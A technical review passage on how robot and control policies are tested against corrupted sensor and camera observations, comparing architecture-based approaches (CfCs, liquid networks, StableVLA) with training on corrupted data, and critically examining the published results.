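The tester draws the offset b once per episode and the noise ε at every step t. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) uses both this model and a noise-only version for a robot hand. A constant offset generally does more harm than noise of similar size.

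### Sensors that stick, saturate or fail in bursts

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated control tasks with faults that a tester can switch on. They report that real sensors frequently get stuck at one value for a while, or drop out and send the agent some default value instead. The suite simulates both faults, and its three standard difficulty levels use these settings:

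| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance that a sensor fails, per step | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Length of a fault, in steps | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of readings affected | 1% | 21% | 53% |

The last row is calculated for one type of fault. If only a working sensor can fail, with probability p per step, and each fault lasts k steps, each sensor is out of action for a share kp/(kp + 1 − p) of the time. At the hard setting, this share is about half.

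Both faults significantly lowered the agents' final performance. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning agents with the faults switched on and scored the same agents, so their results measure how well an agent can learn despite bad sensors, not how an imitator trained on clean demonstrations would cope when a sensor first fails.

A stuck sensor repeats the reading from the moment t₀ at which it froze:

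x′_(i,t) = x_(i,t₀)

When a sensor freezes, its error starts at zero and grows as the robot moves. If a joint turns at 3 radians per second, a sensor frozen for a quarter of a second is wrong by 0.75 radians, or 43 degrees. The same fault is harmless while the joint holds still. A frozen reading is also hard to detect because it was correct a moment ago.

Some faults push the reading to an extreme instead. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, corrupted a single sensor of simulated runners, including HalfCheetah. In one test the sensor always read zero, and in another it always read five. HalfCheetah's first entry is a height in metres, so a reading of five is absurd. A range check would catch it, but a neural network has none and will extrapolate. The result of a single-sensor test also depends heavily on which sensor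 the tester picks. One of the paper's policies, trained with noise on the corrupted sensor, had learned to disregard it.

Sensor failures that come in bursts follow the two-state model described for lost observations, except that each sensor switches between working and failed independently. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) simulates an intersection whose detectors count the cars waiting in each lane. At each step, a working detector has a 1% chance of failing and a failed one has a 5% chance of recovering, so each detector is out one sixth of the time, in outages that average 20 steps. A slower variant uses 0.1% and 0.5%, which keeps the share of time the same but lengthens the average outage to 200 steps.

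These settings need care when a tester moves them to a robot. With 17 sensors that each fail one sixth of the time, an average of nearly three are out at any moment, and all 17 work at only 4.5% of steps. In short episodes, sensors fail too rarely. If every sensor works at the start and an episode lasts 400 steps, the slower variant affects about 10% of readings instead of 17%, and a given sensor never fails in two thirds of episodes. The tester can avoid this by giving each sensor a one-in-six chance of starting the episode in a failed state.

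### Units and standardisation

Software often standardises state vectors as it does pixels, subtracting each entry's mean over the demonstrations and dividing by its standard deviation s_i. Every entry then varies by about one unit, and an offset of b in raw entry i becomes b/s_i.

The table below gives an invented example, a robot arm with four entries. The hand's height is its distance above the table.

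| | Elbow angle (rad) | Elbow speed (rad/s) | Hand height (m) | Gripper opening (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Current reading | 1.60 | −3.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Now apply each corruption twice, once to the raw readings and once to the standardised ones. The noise has σ = 0.1, and its four errors happen to be +0.05, −0.12, +0.08 and −0.03. Dropout sets the elbow speed and the hand height to zero. The offset is +0.1 everywhere. In every case the policy receives standardised values:

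| Corruption | Applied | Elbow angle | Elbow speed | Hand height | Gripper opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.00 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| Noise | before | 1.13 | −1.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Noise | after | 1.05 | −1.62 | −0.42 | 1.97 |
| Dropout | before | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 | 2.00 |
| Dropout | after | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Offset | before | 1.25 | −1.45 | 0.50 | 7.00 |
| Offset | after | 1.10 | −1.40 | −0.40 | 2.10 |

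The raw offset shifts the elbow speed by only 0.05 standard deviations but the gripper opening by 5. The policy receives an opening of 18 centimetres from a gripper that may open to only 8. Any drop in performance would come almost entirely from that one entry, so the test would mainly measure sensitivity to errors in the gripper reading. If the same offset is applied after standardisation, it shifts every entry by 0.1 standard deviations.

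The Real-World RL suite sets one standard deviation for the noise on all observations, so its "hard" level of 1.0 means something different for each entry. Isaac Lab accepts either a single number or one value per entry. In OmniGibson, a simulator for household robots, *sensor_noise_base* adds noise to readings already rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A setting of 0.01 is therefore one per cent of the sensor's full range, or 1.8 degrees for a joint that can turn through 180 degrees.

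Scaling noise by the standard deviation solves the problem of mixed units, but it can produce errors that no sensor would make. In Square, one of Malili's simulated tasks, the arm picks up a nut whose starting position varies between episodes. Across 200 human demonstrations, the standard deviation of that position was 33.4 mm along one horizontal axis, 1.4 mm along the other, and zero in height. Noise scaled to these figures would be 24 times larger along the first axis than along the second, but there is no reason to expect a camera to locate the nut 24 times more accurately in one direction. Malili instead added noise of the same size in millimetres on all three axes. At 12 mm, this noise was 0.36 standard deviations along the first axis and 8.6 along the second.

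Physical units make sense where the tester roughly knows the sensor's errors, and standard deviations are a reasonable fallback for a long vector of mixed quantities. An entry that never varied in the demonstrations needs separate treatment under either rule, because its standard deviation is zero and dividing by it fails.

### What to put in place of a missing value

In the worked example, zeroing the raw hand height gave the policy a reading for a hand on the table, three standard deviations below average, while zeroing the standardised value gave it the average hand height. For the elbow speed, the two gave the same result because its average was already zero. A paper that reports only "dropout with zeros" may therefore be describing either an obvious fault or a subtle one.

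Dropout can do a lot of harm when zero is a plausible reading. In the traffic simulation, a failed detector reports a queue of zero cars, and the controller cannot tell from that number alone whether the lane is empty or the detector is broken.

The tester could also repeat the last good value, so that dropout mimics a stuck sensor. *PredVLA* (2026), which introduces a robot policy with under a million adjustable weights, uses a harsher test that replaces a fraction of the observations with those from an unrelated episode, so every value is realistic but wrong for the situation. Replacing a quarter of the proprioceptive readings that the policy uses to correct its predictions lowered the success rate by 4 to 6 points on two LIBERO suites and by 50 points on a third.

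On a real robot, the software can often detect that a reading is missing and could signal this to the policy through an extra entry in the state vector. A test that fills in the missing reading without flagging it is harder than such a deployment if the policy has learned in training what the extra entry means.

### Entries that depend on each other

State vectors often contain the same information twice. The 23 entries in Malili's tasks include the object's position, the hand's position, and the object's position relative to the hand. If a tester corrupts the object's position but leaves the relative position clean, the policy can recover the true position by combining the relative position with the hand's pose, so the test is a poor measure of how the policy handles bad position readings. If the tester adds independent noise to both, the policy can average two separate readings of the object's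 position, which cuts the error from 12 mm to about 8.5 mm.

Malili corrupted the object's position once, then used the corrupted value and the clean hand pose to recompute the object's position relative to the hand. This kept the two positions consistent, as they would be if both came from one faulty camera.

Suppose a robot computes a joint's speed 20 times a second from the difference between successive angle readings. Independent noise of 0.01 radians in each reading then produces noise of √2 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.28 radians per second, in the speed. A constant offset in the angle doesn't affect the speed because it cancels out, while a stuck angle sensor gives a speed of zero. A test that corrupts angles and speeds independently therefore creates combinations that such a robot would never produce.

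Errors in joint angles also affect the hand position, which many robots calculate from the joints. A one-degree offset in the shoulder angle of an arm extended 0.8 metres moves the calculated hand position by 14 mm.

The same principle applies when the software summarises several sensors in one entry. Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller receives only the longest queue among the lanes that share a green light. If the queues are 7 and 5 cars, a failure of the first detector changes this entry from 7 to 5, while a failure of the summary changes it to 0. With no faults, their controller averaged a travel time of 202 seconds. In the slower variant, controllers trained with failures but without switching off network units averaged 259 seconds when the detectors failed and 437 seconds when the summaries did.

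Orientations are the easiest entries to make invalid. Robots often store an orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. Adding 0.1 to each number breaks this rule, and rescaling them afterwards leaves an error that can be serious or zero, depending on the original orientation. Starting from (0, 0, 0, 1), the result is rotated by 18 degrees. Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same offset gives 0.6 four times, and rescaling restores the original orientation exactly. Dropout that sets all four numbers to zero is worse, because rescaling cannot turn four zeros into an orientation.

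A tester can avoid these problems by applying a small random rotation to the true orientation. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hardware faults for VLAs, does this for the reported pose of the robot's hand. Malili left orientations clean.

### Magnitudes in millimetres and degrees

Several recent robot studies state their corruptions in physical units, which makes them much easier to compare than the runner tests:

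| | Corrupted entry | Noise per axis (standard deviation) | Lasting offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malili | object position | 1.1 to 24 mm | 10 mm, plus 20 or 40 mm depending on the task |
| Cui and colleagues | position and orientation of the hand | 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mm, with 0.5°, 1°, 2°, 4° and 8° | none |
| *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* | estimated pose of the parts | 10 mm in training, up to 30 mm in tests | one shift per episode |

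All three use a noise level of 10 to 12 mm near the middle of their range. These figures are per axis, so the error in three dimensions is about √3 times larger, typically 17 mm at 10 mm per axis. At Cui and colleagues' highest level, 50 mm per axis, it is about 87 mm, more than the 79 mm that the robot's gripper can open.

A position error of the same number of millimetres can still test different things in each study. Malili's policies receive a wrong object position and have no camera to check it against. The VLAs in Cui and colleagues' benchmark receive a wrong position for their own hand, but they also see the hand in the images.

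Physical units also don't make a magnitude realistic. Malili derived the 12 mm level from the demonstrations rather than from a real camera's errors, and Cui and colleagues say they do not claim that even their mildest levels match drift measured on real robots. Someone testing a particular robot would do better to hold it still, record its sensors for a few minutes and use the spread of their readings as σ. This won't reveal an offset; finding one requires comparing the readings with an independent measurement.

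The effect of a bad reading also depends on which parts of the robot receive it. Cui and colleagues corrupt only the hand pose reported to the policy, while the controller that drives the joints still receives the true state. A badly calibrated joint sensor would give both a wrong reading. In a separate check, they tested one VLA with noise in the controller. At 20 mm, the VLA succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 96% when only the pose reported to the policy was noisy.

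## The view that network structure decides robustness

Real sensors can fail in ways that no tester thought to simulate, so some researchers conclude that the network itself should damp disturbances, whether or not they appeared in training. Tumma and colleagues argue that training on altered data helps against some corruptions more than others, and that the underlying problem is "rooted in the model architecture itself". Fu and colleagues, who developed StableVLA, make the same case for large robot policies. They write that no training set can include every possible disturbance, and that a policy trained on simulated ones may only memorise their patterns.

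The best evidence for this view would be two networks with different structures but the same training data and procedure, one of which is more robust to corrupted observations. Few published comparisons keep both the data and the procedure the same.

### Closed-form continuous-time networks

Tumma and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next. They favoured a type called the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). It descends from liquid time-constant networks, whose neurons follow differential equations in which the speed of each neuron's response depends on its input. Solving such equations numerically at every step is slow. A CfC uses an approximate formula for the solution instead, as *Physics-Informed Calibration of Aeromagnetic Compensation in Magnetic Navigation Systems* (2024) explains.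 In the version that Tumma and colleagues used, the new hidden state is

h_t = σ(F) ⊙ G + (1 − σ(F)) ⊙ H

F, G and H are small networks that each receive the current input and the previous hidden state. G and H each output a value between −1 and 1 for every entry of the new state. σ maps F's output to a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If G outputs 0.8, H outputs −0.2 and the weight is 0.7, the new value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.5. The weight depends on the input, so the mixture can change when the observations change.

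The LSTM (long short-term memory), a much older and more common recurrent network, also has gates, but it has a separate memory that it mostly copies from one step to the next. A CfC has no copying path, so old information survives only if the weights keep regenerating it. Tumma and colleagues confirmed that the influence of past inputs fades much faster in their CfCs than in their LSTMs. They consider this an advantage in Atari games, where the right move usually depends on the last few frames and a longer memory may pick up accidental patterns.

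### The singular-value argument

The recurrent weights form a matrix W, here 64 × 64, which multiplies the previous hidden state. Suppose a corrupted observation has changed that state from h to h + e. The error that W passes on to the next step is

W(h + e) − Wh = We

Any matrix acts on a vector by rotating it, stretching it by a separate factor along each of several perpendicular directions, and rotating it again. The stretching factors are the singular values. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so any change in an error's size comes from the singular values. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply an error's length. An error can persist in as many directions as there are singular values well above zero.

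Tumma and colleagues give W a low rank by building it as the product of a 64 × r matrix and an r × 64 matrix, which leaves at most r nonzero singular values. Before training, their full-rank matrix has 64 singular values equal to 1, so every error keeps its full length. With r = 5, a random error keeps on average 5/64 of its squared length, or about 28% of its length. The worst case does not improve, because an error along one of the five remaining directions still keeps its full length.

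They also tried sparsity, which means setting a random share of W's entries permanently to zero. This lowers the spectral norm, but by their account it also spreads an error over more directions. Combining the two methods partly undoes the low rank. A 2 × 2 matrix of ones has rank 1, for example, but changing a single entry to zero gives it rank 2. (In their main text and on their conference poster, Tumma and colleagues write that the singular values fall off faster as the rank rises. The plots in their appendix show the opposite, and the argument needs the opposite.)

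A low-rank W does not protect the action that the agent takes on a bad frame, because the frame enters through the convolutional layers and the input weights, and W handles its effects only at the next step. Low rank can only limit how long the damage lasts. When Tumma and colleagues made the input weights low-rank as well, performance dropped badly. Their analysis also leaves out the convolutional layers, which hold about 620,000 weights in the Atari agents, at least ten times as many as the CfC that follows them. Low rank also shrinks useful memories along with errors, which could hurt an agent that has to remember what is behind an obstruction.

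### Testing the headline against the scores

Tumma and colleagues trained agents for two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and for the HalfCheetah runner, using 100 recorded expert runs for each. They compared the CfC with the LSTM, the GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and the plain recurrent network (RNN). They built 20 versions of each network by combining five ranks (1, 5, 16, 27 and full) with four sparsities (0, 20%, 50% and 80%). A convolutional network without memory brought the total to 81 versions per environment. They trained each recurrent version three times from different random starts and tested the agents over ten episodes, corrupting each input with probability 0.1.

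The table gives expert-normalised scores under corruption for the versions without sparsity. "Low" is the average over the four reduced ranks. (For HalfCheetah, the published table labels two architectures LSTM, and the second is presumably the GRU.)

| | Seaquest, full | Seaquest, low | Alien, full | Alien, low | HalfCheetah, full | HalfCheetah, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
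| LSTM | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| RNN | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GRU | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The paper's main claim is that CfCs with fewer parameters can outperform full-rank, fully connected ones under corruption. This did not happen in Seaquest, the game analysed in most detail. The full-rank CfC without sparsity scored 1.28, the highest of all 81 versions. The best low-rank CfC, with rank 5 and 20% sparsity, scored 1.26, which is a tie given standard errors of 0.03. The result also fits poorly with the singular-value argument. In the trained networks, the spectral norm fell with lower rank or higher sparsity, so the CfC with the best score should have had one of the largest norms of its type.

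The main claim holds in Alien, where the rank-5 CfC without sparsity scored 1.10 and the full-rank one 0.44. On clean frames, however, the full-rank network scored higher, at 1.20 against 0.52. In HalfCheetah, every network scored between about 0.80 and 0.92, and neither rank nor architecture made much difference. The evidence for low rank is better in LSTMs and RNNs, which improved with it in both Atari games.

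The reduction in parameters is also modest. Cutting the recurrent matrices to rank 5 makes a CfC about 17% smaller, because those matrices hold only a fifth of its weights.

The CfC was clearly more robust than the other recurrent networks in Seaquest, but not in Alien. In Seaquest, the full-rank CfC and LSTM were close on clean frames, at 0.97 and 0.90, but the CfC earned more than twice the LSTM's reward under corruption. The advantage wasn't limited to the best version, since the 20 CfCs averaged 0.92 and the other three types averaged between 0.71 and 0.74. In Alien, the CfCs averaged 0.65, the LSTMs 0.62, the RNNs 0.68 and the GRUs 0.71, while the network without memory scored 0.67.

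Some of these differences are probably luck in training. As the rank of the Seaquest CfC rises from 1 to full, its scores are 1.12, 1.12, 0.76, 0.95 and 1.28. The standard errors are 0.05 or less, so chance in the test episodes doesn't explain these changes, and no theory of rank predicts them. Three training runs per version may be too few to average out the luck. Four versions in Alien, two LSTMs and two GRUs, scored exactly 0.08 with a standard error of 0.0, although the two LSTMs had reached about 0.9 on clean frames. Either these agents got stuck in the same way every time or something went wrong in the evaluation.

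Tumma and colleagues do not report the strengths of their corruptions or a separate score for each one. Readers therefore cannot check whether the Seaquest CfC did well under noise, where damping should help, or under cutout, where memory should help.

### Later work on liquid networks

Three of the five researchers behind that experiment also worked on a driving study, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*. It compares liquid time-constant networks with older continuous-time RNNs. For a liquid neuron with a single synapse, the value x changes as

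dx/dt = a(u − x) + b·s·(v − x)

where u is the neuron's resting value, v is the value that the synapse pulls it towards, a and b are constants, and s depends on the input but always lies between 0 and 1. The neuron moves towards a weighted average of u and v. Even an absurd input can't push it past v, which gives a concrete reason to expect some damping. In the older type, the current grows in proportion to the input until a limit on the total takes effect.

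Farsang and colleagues trained both types to keep a car in its lane by imitating a human driver, then ran 125 simulated drives per season. They added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to the camera images. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.32, which falls between the two highest noise severities in ImageNet-C. The liquid networks never left the road, with or without the noise. The older type also stayed on the road when its neurons had a sparse, worm-inspired wiring called a neural circuit policy (NCP), but its fully connected version crashed under noise in both summer and winter.

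This comparison is fairer than most because all the networks trained on the same data, which included images with random brightness, contrast and saturation but no added noise. But the network that failed under noise also crashed on clean winter images, and it had 64 neurons, while the fully connected liquid network had 19. Farsang and colleagues did not test a fully connected network of the older type with 19 neurons, so the failing network's size may be part of the problem.

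Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, returned to lane keeping with newer liquid networks. They compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a decision, with and without noise. The maps changed least in networks where the input controls both the resistance and the capacitance of each neuron. Networks where it controls only the capacitance did no better than ordinary gated networks. A stable map is desirable, but it doesn't measure driving quality, because a policy could keep relying on the right part of the road and still steer badly.

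Support from outside control tasks is even weaker. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (Zong, Bierly and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons and finds significant potential for liquid networks on noisy data. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that liquid networks are more robust than the LSTM, but the task is recognising patterns in sequences, where a wrong output doesn't change the next input.

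The most striking recent result supports the structural view and counts against liquid networks. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a simulation of part of a worm's nervous system inside a robot policy. The circuit has 136 neurons and 1,901 connections, whose strengths never change. Behaviour cloning trains only the layers around it. A small convolutional network compresses four camera frames into 15 numbers, which drive the circuit as electric currents, and a decoder turns the state of the circuit's 80 motor neurons into arm movements.

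Qian and colleagues tested policies on four simulated tasks, with 50 attempts each. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10, between ImageNet-C's two mildest severities, the worm policy succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. The success rate was 8% to 46% for an NCP, which belongs to the liquid family, 0% to 26% for ACT, a transformer that predicts several actions at once, and 28% to 100% for a diffusion policy. The NCP was already weaker on some tasks without noise, with success rates of 62% and 52% on two of them, and it had its own input and output layers. These differences make the comparison unfair to the NCP in some ways, but its success rate fell to 46% or lower on every task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that liquid neurons are robust in themselves.

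Qian and colleagues also came close to the controlled experiment that the structural claim needs. They kept the surrounding layers, the data and the training procedure the same, and replaced only the worm circuit with an LSTM, a transformer, a simple feedforward network or a reservoir (a recurrent network with fixed random weights). When a real robot arm had to push a cup, the worm circuit's success rate stayed above 50% under each of four disturbances, while every replacement's stayed at or below 45%. Since a reservoir's weights are also fixed, freezing the core can't fully explain the worm circuit's advantage.

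The worm policy succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts under normal conditions and in 15 or 16 under each disturbance, while ACT fell from 16 to between 8 and 14. Two of those disturbances, a new background and moved objects, changed the scene rather than the observation alone. The comparison covers only one task from one fixed starting pose. It is also unclear why the circuit helps, because the decoder also receives the image features directly, so noise can reach it without passing through the circuit. The result is promising but needs to be repeated by another group.

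### StableVLA's filter

Fu and colleagues shifted the focus from recurrent memory to how a large policy processes a single image. In a typical VLA, a vision encoder turns the image into features, and a small network called the projector converts them into input for a language model, whose output becomes an action. They compared the features of clean and corrupted images at each stage and found that similarity dropped substantially at the projector. A standard projector passes everything it receives to the language model, including noise.

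Their replacement draws on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what a task requires. If X is the encoder's output, Z the compressed version and S the content that the task needs, the aim is to

minimise I(X; Z) − β·I(Z; S)

I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalises keeping detail about the image, the second rewards keeping what matters, and β sets the balance. Nobody can compute this objective directly for a robot's camera, since S is unknown. Fu and colleagues instead show that, under simplifying assumptions, each step towards the minimum has the form of an attention operation, and they build that operation into the projector.

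It works on channels. The encoder divides an image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers, and a channel is one position in that list, followed across all the patches. The adapter proceeds in three steps:

1. It multiplies each pair of channels patch by patch and adds up the products. The sum is large when the two channels tend to be strong in the same places.
2. It passes each sum through a sigmoid function, which gives a gate between 0 and 1 for that pair.
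3. It builds each output channel as a sum of transformed input channels, weighted by their gates.

The intuition is that an object affects many channels in the same patches, whereas sensor noise is unrelated from channel to channel, so noisy channels should get gates near zero. But the adapter formula in Fu and colleagues' main text would pass a channel unrelated to the others at half strength, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The derivation in their appendix includes an adjustable threshold, absent from the main-text formula, that could close the gate.

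The final projector keeps an ordinary network alongside the filter and adds the two outputs, with the filter's multiplied by about 0.29. Fu and colleagues kept the ordinary path because the filter can remove fine detail that precise movements need. For three of the four LIBERO suites, but not for Long, they also switched a path off at random during training so that the policy would learn to use the filtered features. Because this is a training technique, it makes it harder to tell how much of the robustness comes from the network's structure.

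### Results by severity and by corruption

StableVLA has a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and shares most of its design with VLA-Adapter, its main baseline. Fu and colleagues tested both, along with three larger models, on LIBERO under ImageNet-C's corruptions at severities 3 to 5. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over 18 corruptions (19 for Spatial).

| | Object, clean | Object, 3 | Object, 4 | Object, 5 | Spatial, 5 | Goal, 5 | Long, 5 |
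|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter (0.5 billion) | 96.8 | 71.0 | 44.1 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 47.3 | 26.2 |
| StableVLA (0.5 billion) | 98.8 | 92.4 | 83.6 | 70.2 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 45.3 |
| π0.5 (3 billion) | 99.4 | 97.1 | 88.4 | 76.4 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 47.7 |
| OpenVLA (7 billion) | 69.6 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion) | 98.4 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 52.8 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 40.3 |

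StableVLA's gain over VLA-Adapter is large on every suite, including Long, and the two are nearly equal on clean images. Size doesn't guarantee robustness, since the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA did worst. But OpenVLA-OFT, which starts from the same model and uses a newer fine-tuning recipe, did 50 points better than OpenVLA on Object at severity 5. That gap is larger than the 41 points between StableVLA and VLA-Adapter, and a recipe can change much besides the network's structure.

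An average over 18 corruptions also hides how uneven the failures are. In the appendix, the baseline appears as VLA-Adapter-Pro. Its results on Object at severity 5 average 29.3%, which confirms that it is the same model. It is the one for which blur reduces success to zero while brightness barely matters:

| Object, severity 5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.0 | 64.8 | 58.4 |
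| Gaussian blur | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Defocus blur | 0.0 | 24.8 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 0.0 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Zoom blur | 0.0 | 46.8 | 97.4 |
| Fog | 0.2 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| Contrast | 0.0 | 78.6 | 96.0 |
| Brightness | 98.6 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 42.6 | 65.8 | 100.0 |

StableVLA improved most under fog, contrast changes and noise. It still failed under strong Gaussian blur, as expected, since a filter cannot restore lost detail. Its high scores under brightness changes are weak evidence for the effect of network structure, because Fu and colleagues used random colour changes in training, as is standard for such models. Brighter images were therefore not entirely new to it.

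The gains under fog and reduced contrast are harder to explain. The gates are meant to remove noise that is unrelated from channel to channel, and neither fog nor reduced contrast resembles such noise.

### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Fu and colleagues also tested the filter without the ordinary path beside it. This version resisted noise less well than the full StableVLA, which suggests that filtering alone does not explain the robustness. On Object at severity 5, it succeeded in 15.0% of attempts under Gaussian noise, compared with 64.8% for the full StableVLA. Averaged over all the corruptions, it succeeded in about 53%, compared with 70%.

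Another variant replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the gates share a fixed total. Fu and colleagues report that this version did much worse overall, and they take this as support for keeping the gates independent. The detailed results are less clear. On Object at severity 5, the softmax version also averaged about 70%, and under Gaussian noise it reached 83.0%, better than StableVLA. Its low overall score comes largely from the Spatial suite, where it succeeded only 72.2% of the time on clean images. It therefore seems to have learned that suite badly, which is a different fault from sensitivity to corruption.

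Some of the difference between StableVLA and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO could also come from how they were trained. Fu and colleagues used the published weights of VLA-Adapter but trained StableVLA themselves, after an extra stage of training on general images and text to prepare the new projector.

The StableVLA study retrained VLA-Adapter for a second simulated benchmark, CALVIN, which counts how many of five consecutive instructions a robot completes. StableVLA's gain there was small. It completed an average of 2.77 instructions at severity 3, against 2.56 for VLA-Adapter, and 1.51 against 1.44 at severity 5. It did better under all four kinds of blur. It did worse under all four kinds of noise at severity 3, but at severity 5 it led under three and tied under the fourth. It also did worse under some other corruptions, completing 2.71 instructions under the strongest brightness shift, against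 3.74 for VLA-Adapter. CALVIN is a harder test, with a scene that neither policy saw in training, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the LIBERO result is an artefact. But this is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, and it favours StableVLA's adapter only slightly.

### The real-robot test

Fu and colleagues then tested StableVLA, VLA-Adapter and π0.5 on a two-armed robot with four tasks: placing objects, throwing a small basketball, pouring water and packing a doll into a box. They added Gaussian noise and defocus blur to the images in software. They also smeared oil on the camera lens and, separately, covered it with plastic. These faults are physical, but they also leave the scene unchanged.

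They report how many points each policy lost relative to its own clean score, and by that measure StableVLA did best. Across the four tasks it lost an average of 10 points with oil on the lens, against 20 for π0.5. But π0.5 started from a much higher clean score. Subtracting the losses gives the success rates, shown here in percent and averaged over the four tasks:

| | Clean | Noise | Blur | Oil | Plastic cover |
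|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 83 | 21 | 57 | 63 | 53 |
| VLA-Adapter | 58 | 8 | 23 | 35 | 20 |
| StableVLA | 60 | 33 | 47 | 50 | 48 |

StableVLA beat VLA-Adapter under every corruption, although the two were almost equal on clean images. This is better evidence for StableVLA's adapter than the comparison with π0.5, because Fu and colleagues trained VLA-Adapter on the robot demonstrations they had collected for these tasks. StableVLA succeeded more often than π0.5 only under noise.

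The success rates for oil and the plastic cover come from 40 attempts per policy, so the difference between two policies' rates is uncertain by about 11 points. π0.5's leads of 13 points with oil and 5 with the cover could therefore be chance. Someone who expects a dirty lens has no good reason to choose StableVLA over π0.5 for its success rate, but might still choose it for its much smaller language model.

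## The view that training on corrupted observations decides it

Someone who expects a dirty lens could also leave the network alone and put dirt on the training images. This is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the recorded observations to the training data while keeping the expert's action as the label. In behaviour cloning it gives the loss a second term:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(o_t) − a_t‖² + (λ/N) Σ ‖π_θ(T(o_t)) − a_t‖²

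T is a corruption with randomly chosen settings, and λ sets the weight of the corrupted copies. The view behind the method is that a policy becomes robust to whatever it has seen in training, as long as the expert's action is still right for the corrupted observation. If so, a network's structure matters much less than the observations it learned from.

### When the expert's action stops being a good label

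A corruption leaves the world unchanged, so the recorded action would still work. But the policy can learn that action only if the corrupted observation contains enough information to work it out. Suppose an arm has to pick up a cube, which lay ten centimetres to the left in half the demonstrations and ten to the right in the other half. A cutout now covers the cube. The corrupted images from the two halves look alike, while their labels point in opposite directions. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the labels that go with a given image:

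π*(T(o)) = E[a | T(o)]

So the policy learns to reach for the empty spot in the middle. A diffusion policy can represent two separate options, so it would pick a side at random and be right half the time. More training on such images doesn't help either policy. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a second camera or a memory of earlier frames.

Other alterations fail because they look like a different situation. If software shifts a car's camera image sideways, the result resembles the view from a car that has drifted across the lane, and the recorded steering angle is wrong for that car. Chu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing*, left shifts and rotations out of their training for this reason. But the same shift is a valid corruption if the camera has slipped in its mount, because the car is still in the right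 place. A policy can tell the two cases apart only if something fixed is in view, such as the car's bonnet or the base of a robot arm.

State vectors have the same problem. If an agent receives the distance and direction to its goal, a large offset in those entries would look to it like a different position, where a different action is correct. In *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2023) therefore required that an altered state be physically possible and that the original action still be valid in it. They used their knowledge of the game to choose alterations that met both conditions.

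### A race car, steering networks and a game agent

Chu and colleagues wanted a model race car that could cope with unfamiliar lighting, track textures and backgrounds. Their teacher was a reinforcement-learning network that had overfitted to its training track. The teacher received the clean image, while a student network received a corrupted copy and learned to reproduce the teacher's output. The six corruptions were two kinds of noise, a colour shift, an artificial reflection and two kinds of cutout. One cutout always covered part of the upper image, where it mostly hid background and left the road visible.

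On a simulated track with the same shape but a different appearance, three teachers completed 18%, 30% and 18% of their runs. Students trained on corrupted images completed 39%, 42% and 36%, while students trained on clean images did no better than their teachers. The comparison is well controlled because both groups of students had the same network and the same teachers. The best student, which trained without Gaussian noise, completed 52%. With only 50 runs per student, its 13-point lead over the student trained on all six corruptions could be due to chance.

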